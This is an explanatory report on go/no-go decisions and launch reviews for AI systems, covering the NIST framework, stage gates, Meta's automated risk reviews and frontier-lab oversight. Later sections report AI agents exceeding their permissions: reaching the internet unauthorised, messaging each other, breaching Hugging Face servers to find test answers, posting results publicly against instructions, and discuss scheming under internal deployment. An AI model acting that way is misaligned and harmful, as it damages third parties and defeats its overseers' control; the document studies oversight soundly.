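# Go/no-go decisions and launch reviews for AI systems

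## What the NIST framework asks an organization to decide

A go/no-go decision settles whether a project may continue. An organization that builds or uses an AI system makes this decision before development begins, again before its own staff start using the system, and again before customers or patients do. A gate is a point at which an AI project may not continue without approval from a named person or body. A launch review is the examination of evidence at the gate before release. Reviewers advise the approver, the person or body whose decision is binding. Sign-off is the recorded act by which an approver takes responsibility for letting a system proceed. An approver can also give a no-go, which means the system may not proceed in its present form, or a conditional approval, which lets it proceed within stated limits or once the team has met stated conditions.

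In the United States, a common reference for go/no-go decisions is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. NIST released it on January 26, 2023, according to its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. Congress had called for the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes it as voluntary and intended for organizations of every size and in every sector. A companion document, the Playbook, which NIST calls "neither a checklist nor set of steps", suggests actions for each item in the framework, and organizations may use as many or as few of them as they like.

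The central part of the framework, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four functions. GOVERN covers an organization's policies, roles and culture, and applies across the other three. The organization uses MAP to work out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm, MEASURE to test the system and track its risks, and MANAGE to decide what to do about them. Each function is divided into categories of numbered items, so MANAGE 1.1 is the first item in the first category of MANAGE. NIST expects most users to start with MAP after putting GOVERN in place, but allows any order.

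Version 1.0 of the framework was still current in early December 2026. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In mid-2026 NIST said only that a revised version was in progress and that the Playbook would follow it. Under the numbering rules in the 2023 document, NIST would label a minor revision 1.1 and change the first digit only for a major one. The White House instruction bears most directly on items such as GOVERN 3, on workforce diversity. MANAGE 1.1 mentions none of the listed subjects, so its wording may well survive. NIST has also been adding to the framework, with a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure in April 2026.

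### Two questions in one sentence

MANAGE 1.1 calls for a determination of whether an AI system serves its purpose and meets the goals set for it, and of whether "its development or deployment should proceed". NIST wrote the item in the passive voice ("A determination is made") and did not specify who makes the determination. The item also combines two questions that need different kinds of answer.

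Whether a system achieves its purpose is largely a matter of testing. The third chapter of the *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), reproduced in the policy archive AGORA, follows the standards body ISO in defining validation as confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. A team with clear requirements and a good test set can do that. Deciding whether development or deployment should proceed requires a judgment about risks, benefits and alternatives. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook's chapter on that function, explains in its discussion of the item that AI may not be the right solution for a given task, and that standard risk management practice is to formally weigh a system's negative risks against its benefits.

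A system can therefore do what its makers intended and still deserve a no-go. NIST's *Map*, the Playbook chapter on context, opens with "Highly accurate and optimized systems can cause harm," and the framework's third chapter counts accurate but opaque systems among the undesirable ones. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019), a study in NIST's reference list, examined a commercial program that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The program predicted patients' future medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient was considerably sicker than a white patient with the same score. According to the study, removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra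 help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Although the program predicted costs well, an approver who asked whether hospitals should use it to ration care would have had good grounds to refuse.

One could fairly object that the program's real purpose was to find the patients in greatest need, and that it failed at that. The wording of the purpose therefore matters. Ordinary testing could catch the problem if the organization writes down "find the sickest patients", but if it writes down "predict costs", the problem surfaces only when somebody asks whether to proceed. NIST says in the Playbook that defining a system's specific business purpose, in the context of wider societal values, makes go/no-go decisions clearer.

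When a system does not achieve its purpose, the decision is simpler at release than during development. Deploying an inaccurate or unreliable system adds risk and brings little benefit, so the answer will normally be no. During development, the same test results may only mean that the work is unfinished, and they can justify three more months of engineering. NIST puts "development or deployment" into one phrase, so an organization has to state which of them it is deciding on at a given gate.

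### The earlier decision, and the evidence for the later one

The framework's first go/no-go decision comes before MANAGE 1.1, at the end of MAP. By then, NIST writes, an organization should understand the system's setting and likely effects well enough to make "an initial go/no-go decision" about whether to design, build or deploy it. If the organization decides to proceed, it moves on to MEASURE and MANAGE.

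At this early point there may be nothing to test, so the decision rests mostly on written material: the intended uses and settings, the expected benefits, the costs of errors, and an estimate of how likely and how large each impact is. For those estimates, NIST points to past uses of AI in similar contexts, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the team. The Playbook adds a search for alternatives that use no AI. In 2022, the American Civil Liberties Union commented on the framework's second draft that it needed more substantial guidance on whether to build a system at all, including on non-AI options.

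In the Playbook's notes on MAP 1.5, the item on risk tolerance, NIST also advises that a go/no-go decision can take account of what stakeholders say but should stay independent of their vested financial or reputational interests. Where mapping the risk is "prohibitively difficult", NIST suggests that the organization may consider a no-go for that system. This suggestion matters for new kinds of system, with which there is little experience. In *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's opening chapter, NIST cautions that being unable to measure a risk does not make it either high or low. The two passages are compatible, because an approver may refuse a system whose risk is unknown without claiming that the risk is large. Still, "may consider" is weak wording, and a team that wants to launch can read it as permission to carry on.

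MEASURE supplies the evidence for the later determination through what NIST calls test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification checks whether the builders met the specification, and validation checks whether the result suits its intended use. Two items in MEASURE correspond to the two halves of MANAGE 1.1. MEASURE 2.5, which bears on whether the system achieves its purpose, requires a demonstration that the system is valid and reliable, and a record of how far the results generalize beyond the conditions of development. MEASURE 2.6, which bears on whether to proceed, requires a demonstration that the system is safe, that it can fail safely, and that its residual negative risk does not exceed the organization's risk tolerance. This is the closest the framework comes to a pass mark.

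Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, but NIST defines it in two ways. Its opening chapter uses the definition from an ISO guide, the risk remaining after treatment, while MANAGE 1.4 defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". The difference matters when safeguards reduce a risk without removing it. If a filter blocks nine harmful outputs in ten, the tenth counts as residual risk under the ISO definition, but a team using the MANAGE 1.4 wording could list the risk as mitigated and leave it out of the total. That would make the system look safer at the launch review than it is, so the ISO definition is the safer one for an approver to require.

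The numbering of the items can also mislead. The decision in MANAGE 1.1 is listed before MANAGE 1.2 to 1.4, which cover prioritizing risks, planning responses to them and documenting the residual risk. An approver who has to compare residual risk with a tolerance needs the results of those later items first. The framework allows this, since NIST says that its actions are not necessarily an ordered set of steps, but an organization that worked through the list in order would decide before it knew what risk it was accepting.

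Testing before release cannot permanently settle a go/no-go decision. NIST notes that risks measured in a laboratory may differ from those that emerge in operation, that latent risks can grow as systems adapt, and that people can game or oversimplify the metrics.

In GOVERN 2.3, NIST makes the organization's executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. This does not oblige a chief executive to attend every review. NIST evidently expects some delegation, since one of the Playbook's documentation questions concerns the "delegation of authorities" among personnel, but GOVERN 2.3 does not specify which decisions executives may delegate and which must come back to them. This omission matters because, as NIST warns in *Govern*, risk management works less well when people are unsure who is responsible for what and who answers to whom. NIST gave more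 direct advice in voluntary practices it published with two US security agencies in October 2026. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the advice is to start training runs, evaluations or deployments only when leadership is satisfied with the risk.

GOVERN 2.3 is also in tension with the advice on vested interests, because the executives who answer for the organization's risks often have the most to gain from a launch. Moving the decision to somebody with less at stake makes it more independent, but that person may lack the standing to stop a product.

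### What the Playbook leaves open

For MANAGE 1.1 itself the Playbook has five suggested actions. NIST recommends that organizations:

- consider the trustworthiness characteristics when they evaluate a system's negative risks and benefits;
- use TEVV results when they consider how to treat risks;
- track risks and benefits throughout the system's life, including after deployment;
- regularly assess and document performance against the trustworthiness characteristics, and the trade-offs between risks and opportunities;
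- evaluate trade-offs in connection with real uses and impacts, including those that the MAP work identified.

The characteristics are validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy, and fairness. They can conflict, for instance when the most accurate model is the hardest to interpret. Measurement can reveal such a conflict but, according to the chapter in AGORA's copy, does not show how to resolve it.

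All five actions are sensible preparation, but an organization could carry out every one of them, produce test results and trade-off analyses, and release the system without anyone deciding that it should be released. The Playbook's three documentation questions for the item cover how the technical specifications fit the system's goals, whether the metrics are consistent with its goals and constraints, and what the organization expects to achieve. These mostly concern the system's purpose, and answering them would not produce a record of who made the determination, when, or what it was.

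An organization therefore has to decide for itself who the approver is and what form the review takes. A meeting, a written circulation and a single manager's reading of a report would all be consistent with the five actions, as would a review attended only by the system's builders.

The framework also leaves the range of outcomes open. "Should proceed" suggests a yes or no, but most systems fall somewhere in between. Other parts of the framework offer a partial list of options. MANAGE 1.3 lists four responses to a risk (mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it), but these apply to single risks and not to the system as a whole. The introduction to MEASURE mentions recalibration, mitigation of impacts, and removal of a system from design, development, production or use. An organization has to assemble its own set of possible decisions from these pieces and say what each one permits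 the team to do next.

The last gap is the threshold, which NIST leaves out deliberately. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organization is prepared to accept in pursuit of its aims, and NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" because acceptable risk changes over time and depends heavily on the application, the law and the norms of a sector. NIST says organizations should follow established guidelines where they exist and define a reasonable tolerance themselves where they don't. A voluntary document for all sectors could hardly do otherwise, since a limit that suited a spam filter would be useless for a diagnostic tool. NIST also concedes that, as long as the difficulties of specifying tolerances remain unresolved, a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable in some contexts.

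NIST comes closest to setting a limit of its own in a passage on unacceptable risk. If an AI system is about to have a significant negative impact, is already doing severe harm, or carries a risk of catastrophe, NIST says the organization should stop developing and deploying it "in a safe manner" until it can manage the risks sufficiently. The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC, 2023), which advises the US government, quoted this passage and concluded that a government planning to implement the framework would need to define its own risk tolerance, just as a company would. Applying the passage requires a risk tolerance because somebody still has to decide when an impact is significant and when the risks are managed sufficiently.

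A scoring method doesn't determine how much risk an organization should accept. The NIST Playbook describes a typical approach, in which an organization multiplies the impact of a harm by its likelihood and places the result on a scale such as red, amber and green. On scales of one to five, a rare disaster (impact five, likelihood one) and a frequent nuisance (impact one, likelihood five) both score five. The organization still has to decide whether five is acceptable, and whether it should be acceptable in both cases. Two organizations could follow the framework faithfully, look at the same evidence about the same system and reach opposite decisions because their risk tolerances differ. The Playbook does advise organizations to identify a maximum tolerance above which they will not deploy a system. An approver can apply that maximum in a launch review only if it is expressed as a threshold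 that can be compared with test results.

### The gate in Cooper's stage-gate model

The parts that NIST leaves out are familiar from product development. In a 1990 article, Robert Cooper, a Canadian researcher on product development, described the stage-gate model, in which a company divides a project into stages, such as preliminary assessment, development, testing and launch, and puts a gate before each. Every gate has three elements: the deliverables that the project leader must bring, the criteria by which the company judges the project, and an output, which is a decision and, if the project goes on, an agreed plan for the next stage. Cooper also specified that the decision belongs to a group of gatekeepers, senior managers from different parts of the company with enough authority to commit the money and people that the next stage needs.

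Four decisions are possible. Go moves the project to the next stage, and kill ends it. Hold suspends it, for example because another project has a better claim on the same staff. Recycle sends it back to repeat work that was incomplete or not good enough. In AI reviews, kill, hold and recycle all count as no-go, and it helps a team a great deal to know which one it has received.

NIST's notes on MANAGE 1.1 cite guidance on model risk for banks, work on algorithmic impact assessment and a template from Microsoft, among other sources, but not Cooper. The framework still fits Cooper's model with little adjustment. The findings from MAP, the TEVV results and the statement of residual risk are deliverables. Risk tolerance provides criteria once the organization has turned it into thresholds. Executive leadership under GOVERN 2.3, or whoever holds its delegated authority, acts as gatekeeper.

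Cooper's model fits AI systems least well on whose losses count. Cooper designed gates to stop companies from spending money on products that would fail in the market, so gatekeepers who killed a project were protecting their own budget. The harm from an AI system may fall on patients, job applicants or strangers who take no part in the review, and killing the project may lose the gatekeepers a product they could have sold. Senior managers who judge commercial risk well may not judge the risk to other people well. The timing also differs. In Cooper's model the last gate comes before launch, and a later review looks back at how the project went. An AI system can change after release, through an update or because people use it in new ways. NIST advises ceasing deployment when risks become unacceptable, which implies that an approver must also be able to withdraw approval.

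## Choose which systems are reviewed and when

An approver can refuse a system only if someone submits it for review, so an organization must decide which systems to review and when. A review can take place at six points in a system's life. Few systems need a full review at all six, and the choice depends on what an approver could know by each point and what would be lost by refusing the system then.

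| Gate | What an approver can know | What it costs to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | The purpose, the people affected, the alternatives, and how similar systems have fared elsewhere | A proposal and some staff time |
| Start of training or purchase | The data and design, or the vendor's test results and perhaps a trial on the buyer's own data | Little beforehand; a contract or a large computing bill afterwards |
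| Internal deployment | Test results for the finished system under laboratory conditions | Staff lose a tool, and work that depends on it slows down |
| Limited release | How the system behaved when staff used it, including failures that the tests missed | A delay, and some disappointed early customers |
| General release | Results from a small number of outside users | Revenue, announced dates, and ground lost to competitors |
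| Material change | A long record of the old version in use, and much less about the new one | Little if the old version can stay; a great deal if people rely on a system that has to be withdrawn |

Refusing a project wastes the least work at the concept gate, though the approver also knows least about it then. The gate suits objections that no test result could answer, such as that the organization shouldn't rank job applicants by their facial expressions at all. An organization will probably have to write its own questions for this gate, because few of the available tools address it. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) sorted 226 tools for responsible AI by the stage of work they address and the people they serve. Most were for designers and developers handling data, building models and testing them. Comparatively few were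 for an organization's leaders, or for the value proposition stage, when a team asks whether adding AI would bring a net benefit over current practice. Only 36.3% of the tools came with any evidence that their makers had checked whether they were usable or effective.

When an organization buys its AI, the review before purchase deserves the most effort, because the vendor can refuse new requests once the contract is signed. Until then, the buyer can insist on seeing test results, running a trial with its own data and getting notice of later changes to the model.

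Hospitals have some of the longest experience with a full sequence of reviews. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models* (Bedoya et al., 2022) describes how Duke University Health System oversees algorithms that inform patient care. A team registers its model and then takes it through development, silent evaluation, effectiveness evaluation and general deployment, with a review between phases. To enter silent evaluation, the team needs evidence that the model performs well on past records. The model then runs on current patients while clinicians do not see its output. If it still performs well, and the team has a plan for how clinicians will use it, a limited group starts working with it. General deployment requires evidence from that trial and a plan for monitoring. Duke began adding models to this portfolio in January 2021 and was managing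 52 when the paper appeared. That count does not separate approvals from refusals, so it does not show how often the reviews stopped a model.

Unlike the table, silent evaluation gives Duke's reviewers evidence from real conditions before anyone relies on the system. It works because a prediction that nobody reads cannot change a patient's treatment. Testing an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by itself, doesn't offer the same protection because the agent can do damage during the test.

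### Sorting systems by risk

Reviewers' time is limited, and most AI projects in a large organization are fairly routine. Suppose that staff propose 200 systems a year and that a full review takes 40 hours. Reviewing them all would take 8,000 hours, a year's work for four or five people. If reviewers instead spend an hour screening each proposal and pick out 20 for full review, the total falls to 1,000 hours. Screening also improves the full reviews, because people who have to read 200 files a year will not read any of them closely.

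Screening usually starts with a one- or two-page intake form. A useful form covers what the system will do, whom it affects, what data it handles, what it can do without human approval, and whether its mistakes can be undone. The answers determine the system's risk tier. In a simple three-tier scheme, the team registers a low-risk system and follows standing rules, a single reviewer reads the file for a medium-risk system, and only a high-risk system goes to a launch review.

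Placing a system in too low a tier is dangerous because the intake form may then be the only document anyone outside the team reads. The team that fills in the form knows the system best but also gains most from a low rating. Even honest teams can rate a system too low. For example, a team could have described the patient-selection program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied as a tool for forecasting costs, which sounds low-risk. A team may also choose "low" simply because it has seen no harm yet.

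Some precautions take little effort. The team can report facts on the form, such as whether the output affects anyone's medical care, and someone outside the team can assign the rating. An answer of "don't know" can move a system up a tier. Reviewers can also fully review a random sample of low-tier systems each quarter. If several belong in a higher tier, the form needs rewriting, and reviewers should reconsider whether the other low-tier systems are safe.

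### Meta's automated product reviews

Meta has taken this kind of sorting further than any other company whose process is publicly known. Human reviewers used to have to approve each new feature for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp before it reached users. In May 2025 Allyn and Bond, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025), reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" from an AI system, which would list the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. Before launch, the team itself would confirm that it had met those requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those that raised new risks, but the product team would decide whether to request a human review.

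Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told the reporters that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges product teams partly on how fast they launch. Krieger added that self-assessments of this kind had in the past turned into box-checking that missed significant risks. A former executive said that launching more things faster, with less scrutiny and opposition, means higher risks. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought, however, that automation could cut duplicated work and that a company wanting both speed and quality would need more AI, as long as people kept a check on it.

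Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the company's own documents, which showed that Meta was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Rob Sherman, a privacy executive at Meta, described a similar scope in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, saying the process would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security. He argued that automation would handle only questions that need no nuanced discussion, such as whether a product follows fixed rules on deleting data, and that a person would handle anything the system flagged or did not cover.

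That division of labor is reasonable, because many questions within a sensitive subject can be routine. But it depends on the questionnaire. The system can flag only what engineers reveal in their answers, and their employer rewards speed. The audits Meta mentioned are therefore the most important part of its reply. They would be more convincing if outsiders could see how often the auditors disagreed with the system.

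Meta continued to automate its risk assessments despite criticism. In September 2025 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argued in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that AI cannot accurately assess risks that are partly social, or make up for flaws in Meta's own policies. The point about policies would also apply to human reviewers who had to follow them. The following month Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told employees that the company would shrink its risk team and automate most of the manual assessments. More than 100 people lost their jobs, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), and Protti's memo credited the automated process with "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* pointed out that the affected teams seem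 to have been those responsible for Meta's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. Under that settlement the company paid $5 billion and accepted independent audits every other year until 2039.

By March 2026, *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (Protti, 2026) described AI as part of the core of the program, where it prefills documents, finds the legal requirements that apply and looks for problems throughout development. Protti also said that AI "doesn't replace human judgment" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Meta Deploys AI to Accelerate and Enhance Risk Review During Product Development*), but it had plainly replaced some of the judgment of the reviewers who left in October. That doesn't show whether the reviews got better or worse, and so far the claims of greater accuracy come from Meta itself.

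### Why release is too late for frontier models

If a company can review an ordinary product only once, just before release is a sensible time, because that is when outsiders are first exposed to the risk. That timing does not suit frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because their developers use them heavily before release and may never release some of them.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an April 2025 report from the safety organization Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available for access or use only within the organization that developed it. A developer has strong reasons to keep its best model to itself, since a model that can do AI research helps its owner pull further ahead of competitors. Some systems might never be released, so a release gate would never apply to them. The internal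 version may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the one customers get. The researchers worry most about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers do not share. A scheming model used for the developer's own research could gain access and resources before anyone noticed.

The researchers recommend that developers extend their safety policies to internal use and test for scheming before staff get access. Each developer would set tiers of access according to need and create two bodies: an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board to supervise decisions, and an Internal Deployment Team to enforce the rules through technical monitoring and human review. Selected staff and government agencies would receive a description of the model and its tests before internal deployment. The researchers looked for precedents in other industries and found that rules for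 dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides also limit internal access and use. They acknowledged that outsiders knew little about what AI companies were doing internally, so the threat scenarios in 2025 rested mainly on reasoning.

Developers' answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) differed on when outside testing finished. One developer reported that outside evaluators had completed some of their tests, including those for scheming and cyberattack skills, before broad internal deployment. Another reported that outside testing finished only afterwards.

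A serious objection to requiring approval before internal use is that developers learn what their tests have missed when staff use the system. In 2026, OpenAI gave some staff access to a model built to work alone for long periods, and it behaved in ways that no existing test had covered. In one case it published a result on a public website after being told to post it only on the company's internal chat. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts that the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access. If OpenAI had required complete evidence before giving any employee access, it might never have learned what to test for. This supports approving internal use in small, monitored steps, including the first, with somebody able to stop it.

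OpenAI published that account on July 20, 2026. The next day it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The trouble had started in May, while OpenAI was training several research models it did not intend to release. Late that month an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents in an evaluation. The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

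On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the service. The company then resumed its cybersecurity tests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that tracks the commitments OpenAI made when it restructured, dates this to July 7. Within days, agents looking for answers to their test had got into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reported. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own models four days later.

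A release gate would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the model that did most of the damage was never meant for release. The tests involved were themselves preparation for deployment decisions. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it runs such tests to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they will need. To do this, it had left off many of the protections in customers' versions, and its system for monitoring models' reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

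The decisions of June 27 and July 7 to let the work continue were in effect go/no-go decisions, although nobody had set them up that way. It would be unfair to blame the on-call staff too heavily. They had an alert, but another team had the observations from May, and OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July response did not know how significant the agents' communication was. A formal gate before the restart might have helped by making somebody collect what the company already knew. These decisions have received little outside scrutiny. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis but limited it to July 7 through 13. That period excludes the June decision.

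OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default in June, when work continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. Pausing is a better default when an agent can do a great deal of harm overnight.

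OpenAI announced a broader rule on November 18, 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, when it stays in sealed-off environments; internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work; and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next, and an internal advisory group and a board committee also have a role. Reviewers look for different things at each stage. During research, the company trusts the model least and relies mainly on containment and monitoring. At internal deployment, according to ITHome's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, employees can give a model access to the wider internet, internal chat, code and company infrastructure. From then on, safety depends less on containment and more on the model's own behavior.

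These two reviews would not have covered the July tests either, because those tests took place during the research stage. OpenAI has been adding gates there as well. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, OpenAI now also requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe.

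An earlier approach tied the timing of the gate to the model's abilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability and during development for one with "Critical" capability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. This applies the strictest controls to the most dangerous models. But a developer learns which level a model has reached by testing it, and by then development is well under way. OpenAI decided on August 7, 2026 that its Astra model might have reached the critical level in cybersecurity, after it had trained and tested versions of the model. Until the test results are in, a cautious developer would assume a new model is at the higher level.

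Stopping at these early gates is expensive. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says this came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The large run restarted on August 28, according to Not For Private Gain. In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models again, this time for 11 days, after a model in training got limited internet access despite the new controls. Because a model keeps changing during a training run, approval to begin the run cannot be final.

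### Changes that reopen an approval

An approver judges a particular system in particular conditions, using evidence that is mostly limited to them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every environment it might encounter. When the system or its conditions change, part of the old evidence no longer applies.

A new model version is the most obvious trigger for a review and the easiest to miss, particularly for a buyer whose supplier updates the model without changing the product name. Developers also update models without retraining them from scratch. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its published safety reports when further training changes a model's capabilities or when new integrations increase the risk. It must also consider at least every six months whether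 the reports for its most capable models need an update. These commitments have a gap because their framework largely concerns models deployed outside the company, as Not For Private Gain points out, while the older Preparedness Framework also covers internal ones.

New tools can change a model's risk more than a new version does. A model that drafts emails poses a modest risk, which grows if the model is allowed to send them, even though its test scores stay the same. Removing protections can also raise the risk. When OpenAI repeated the test from the Hugging Face incident with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. An approval should therefore specify the whole system, including the instructions, safeguards and permissions around the model, and lapse if anyone removes one of them.

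New users bring new risks even when nothing technical changes. A hospital's model may perform worse at a second hospital with different patients, and a chatbot approved for office workers needs another review before children use it. A new purpose calls for the fullest review, because the original approver never weighed its benefits and harms. The program that predicted medical costs would have been fairly harmless if a budget office had used it. Teams seldom announce a new purpose. They just start using a tool for something else, so asking the system's owner each year how people use it may reveal uses that nobody reported on a change form.

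New evidence can also justify reopening an approval even if the system hasn't changed. Under the Preparedness Framework, new data can lead to another review of an assessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments.

None of these triggers requires repeating the whole launch review. A short change form can go through the same sorting as the original intake form, and a reviewer can ask for new evidence only on the points the change affects. The team should compare the new version with the one the approver last reviewed. If it compares each version only with the one before, ten small updates can add up to a large change that nobody approved.

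## Decide who may approve, delay or refuse

Organizations assign approval in four main ways. The product owner can approve the launch. An executive can decide on the advice of a release board, a standing group that holds launch reviews. A committee can have the power to veto the executive's decision. Or the organization may need the agreement of an outside authority, such as a regulator. The ratings below are rough, and much depends on the people involved.

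| Who decides | Knowledge of the system | Independence from the launch target | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product owner | Highest | Lowest, since launching is usually the owner's job | Hours or days | One clear name, but often too junior to answer for serious harm |
| Executive, on a board's advice | Good if the advisers have read the evidence | Partial, since the executive also answers for revenue | Days or weeks | Clear, provided somebody records the advice |
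| Committee with a veto | Depends on its staff and on what the company shows it | Good if members do not report to the executive | Weeks, unless it can meet at short notice | Spread over several members |
| Outside authority | Lowest at the start | Highest, though politicians may lean on it | Weeks or months | Public, but the developer may feel less responsible afterwards |

A product owner's approval is enough for a routine system whose mistakes are easy to undo, but it works badly when the owner gains from the launch and other people bear the harm. Meta moved toward approval by product owners when it automated its product reviews.

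An executive can weigh a launch against everything else the organization is doing, which an advisory board usually can't. But the board's advice has little effect if the executive can ignore it without consequence. It helps to require the board to give its advice in writing before the decision, and to require an executive who departs from it to write down why.

Approving, delaying and refusing are separate powers, and an organization can give them to different people. Suppose three reviewers look at every launch. Each has an even chance of noticing a serious flaw and raises a false alarm over one sound system in ten. If any one of them can stop a launch, they stop about 88% of the flawed systems, but also 27% of the sound ones. If stopping a launch takes two of them, they stop only half of the flawed systems and about 3% of the sound ones. Those figures assume the reviewers judge independently.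 In practice they read the same file and tend to miss the same things, so extra reviewers would help less.

A reasonable compromise is to let any reviewer delay a launch for a few days and leave refusal to the approver. A three-day delay usually does little harm, even if it proves needless, and it gives the reviewer time to persuade the others or find out that the worry was unfounded.

### How OpenAI divides the decision

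At OpenAI, an executive makes the decision after receiving advice, and a committee can overrule the executive. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated evaluations on a model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has reached a High or Critical level of dangerous capability, and it can first ask for deeper study, such as tests by outside specialists.

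If the model has reached one of those levels, the group reviews a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better ones or a more limited release. None of these options is equivalent to Cooper's "kill". OpenAI also expects the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

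OpenAI's leadership, meaning the CEO or a person the CEO designates, makes the final go/no-go decision and accepts any residual risk. Leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. It also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Leadership can decide without the group's participation because OpenAI did not want the group to be able to "filibuster".

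That last rule lets the CEO skip the advice even when the advisers are ready to give it. The rule has a fair purpose, since an advisory group that could hold up a launch by not answering would have a veto that nobody had given it. But a deadline would have solved that problem by letting leadership go ahead if the group had not replied within, for example, ten days. A CEO who also chooses the advisers, and can replace them after a year, is under little pressure from them.

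The group's main protection is the written record. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An executive who overruled the group would therefore find it hard to hide this from employees. For major deployments, the company also promises to publish its reasons.

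The Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI set up in May 2024, is above leadership. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved its safety concerns. The Preparedness Framework, published two months later, was vaguer. It allowed the committee to review decisions and demand reports, and the board to reverse a decision "where necessary".

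The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The original nonprofit kept control. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, could have objected to the change. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the committee would belong to the nonprofit and would have "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if it falls within the company's own risk thresholds.

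That last power matters because the Preparedness Framework sets thresholds only for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Without that power, the committee would have had no clear grounds to stop a model that was dangerous in some other way, for example because it manipulated teenagers.

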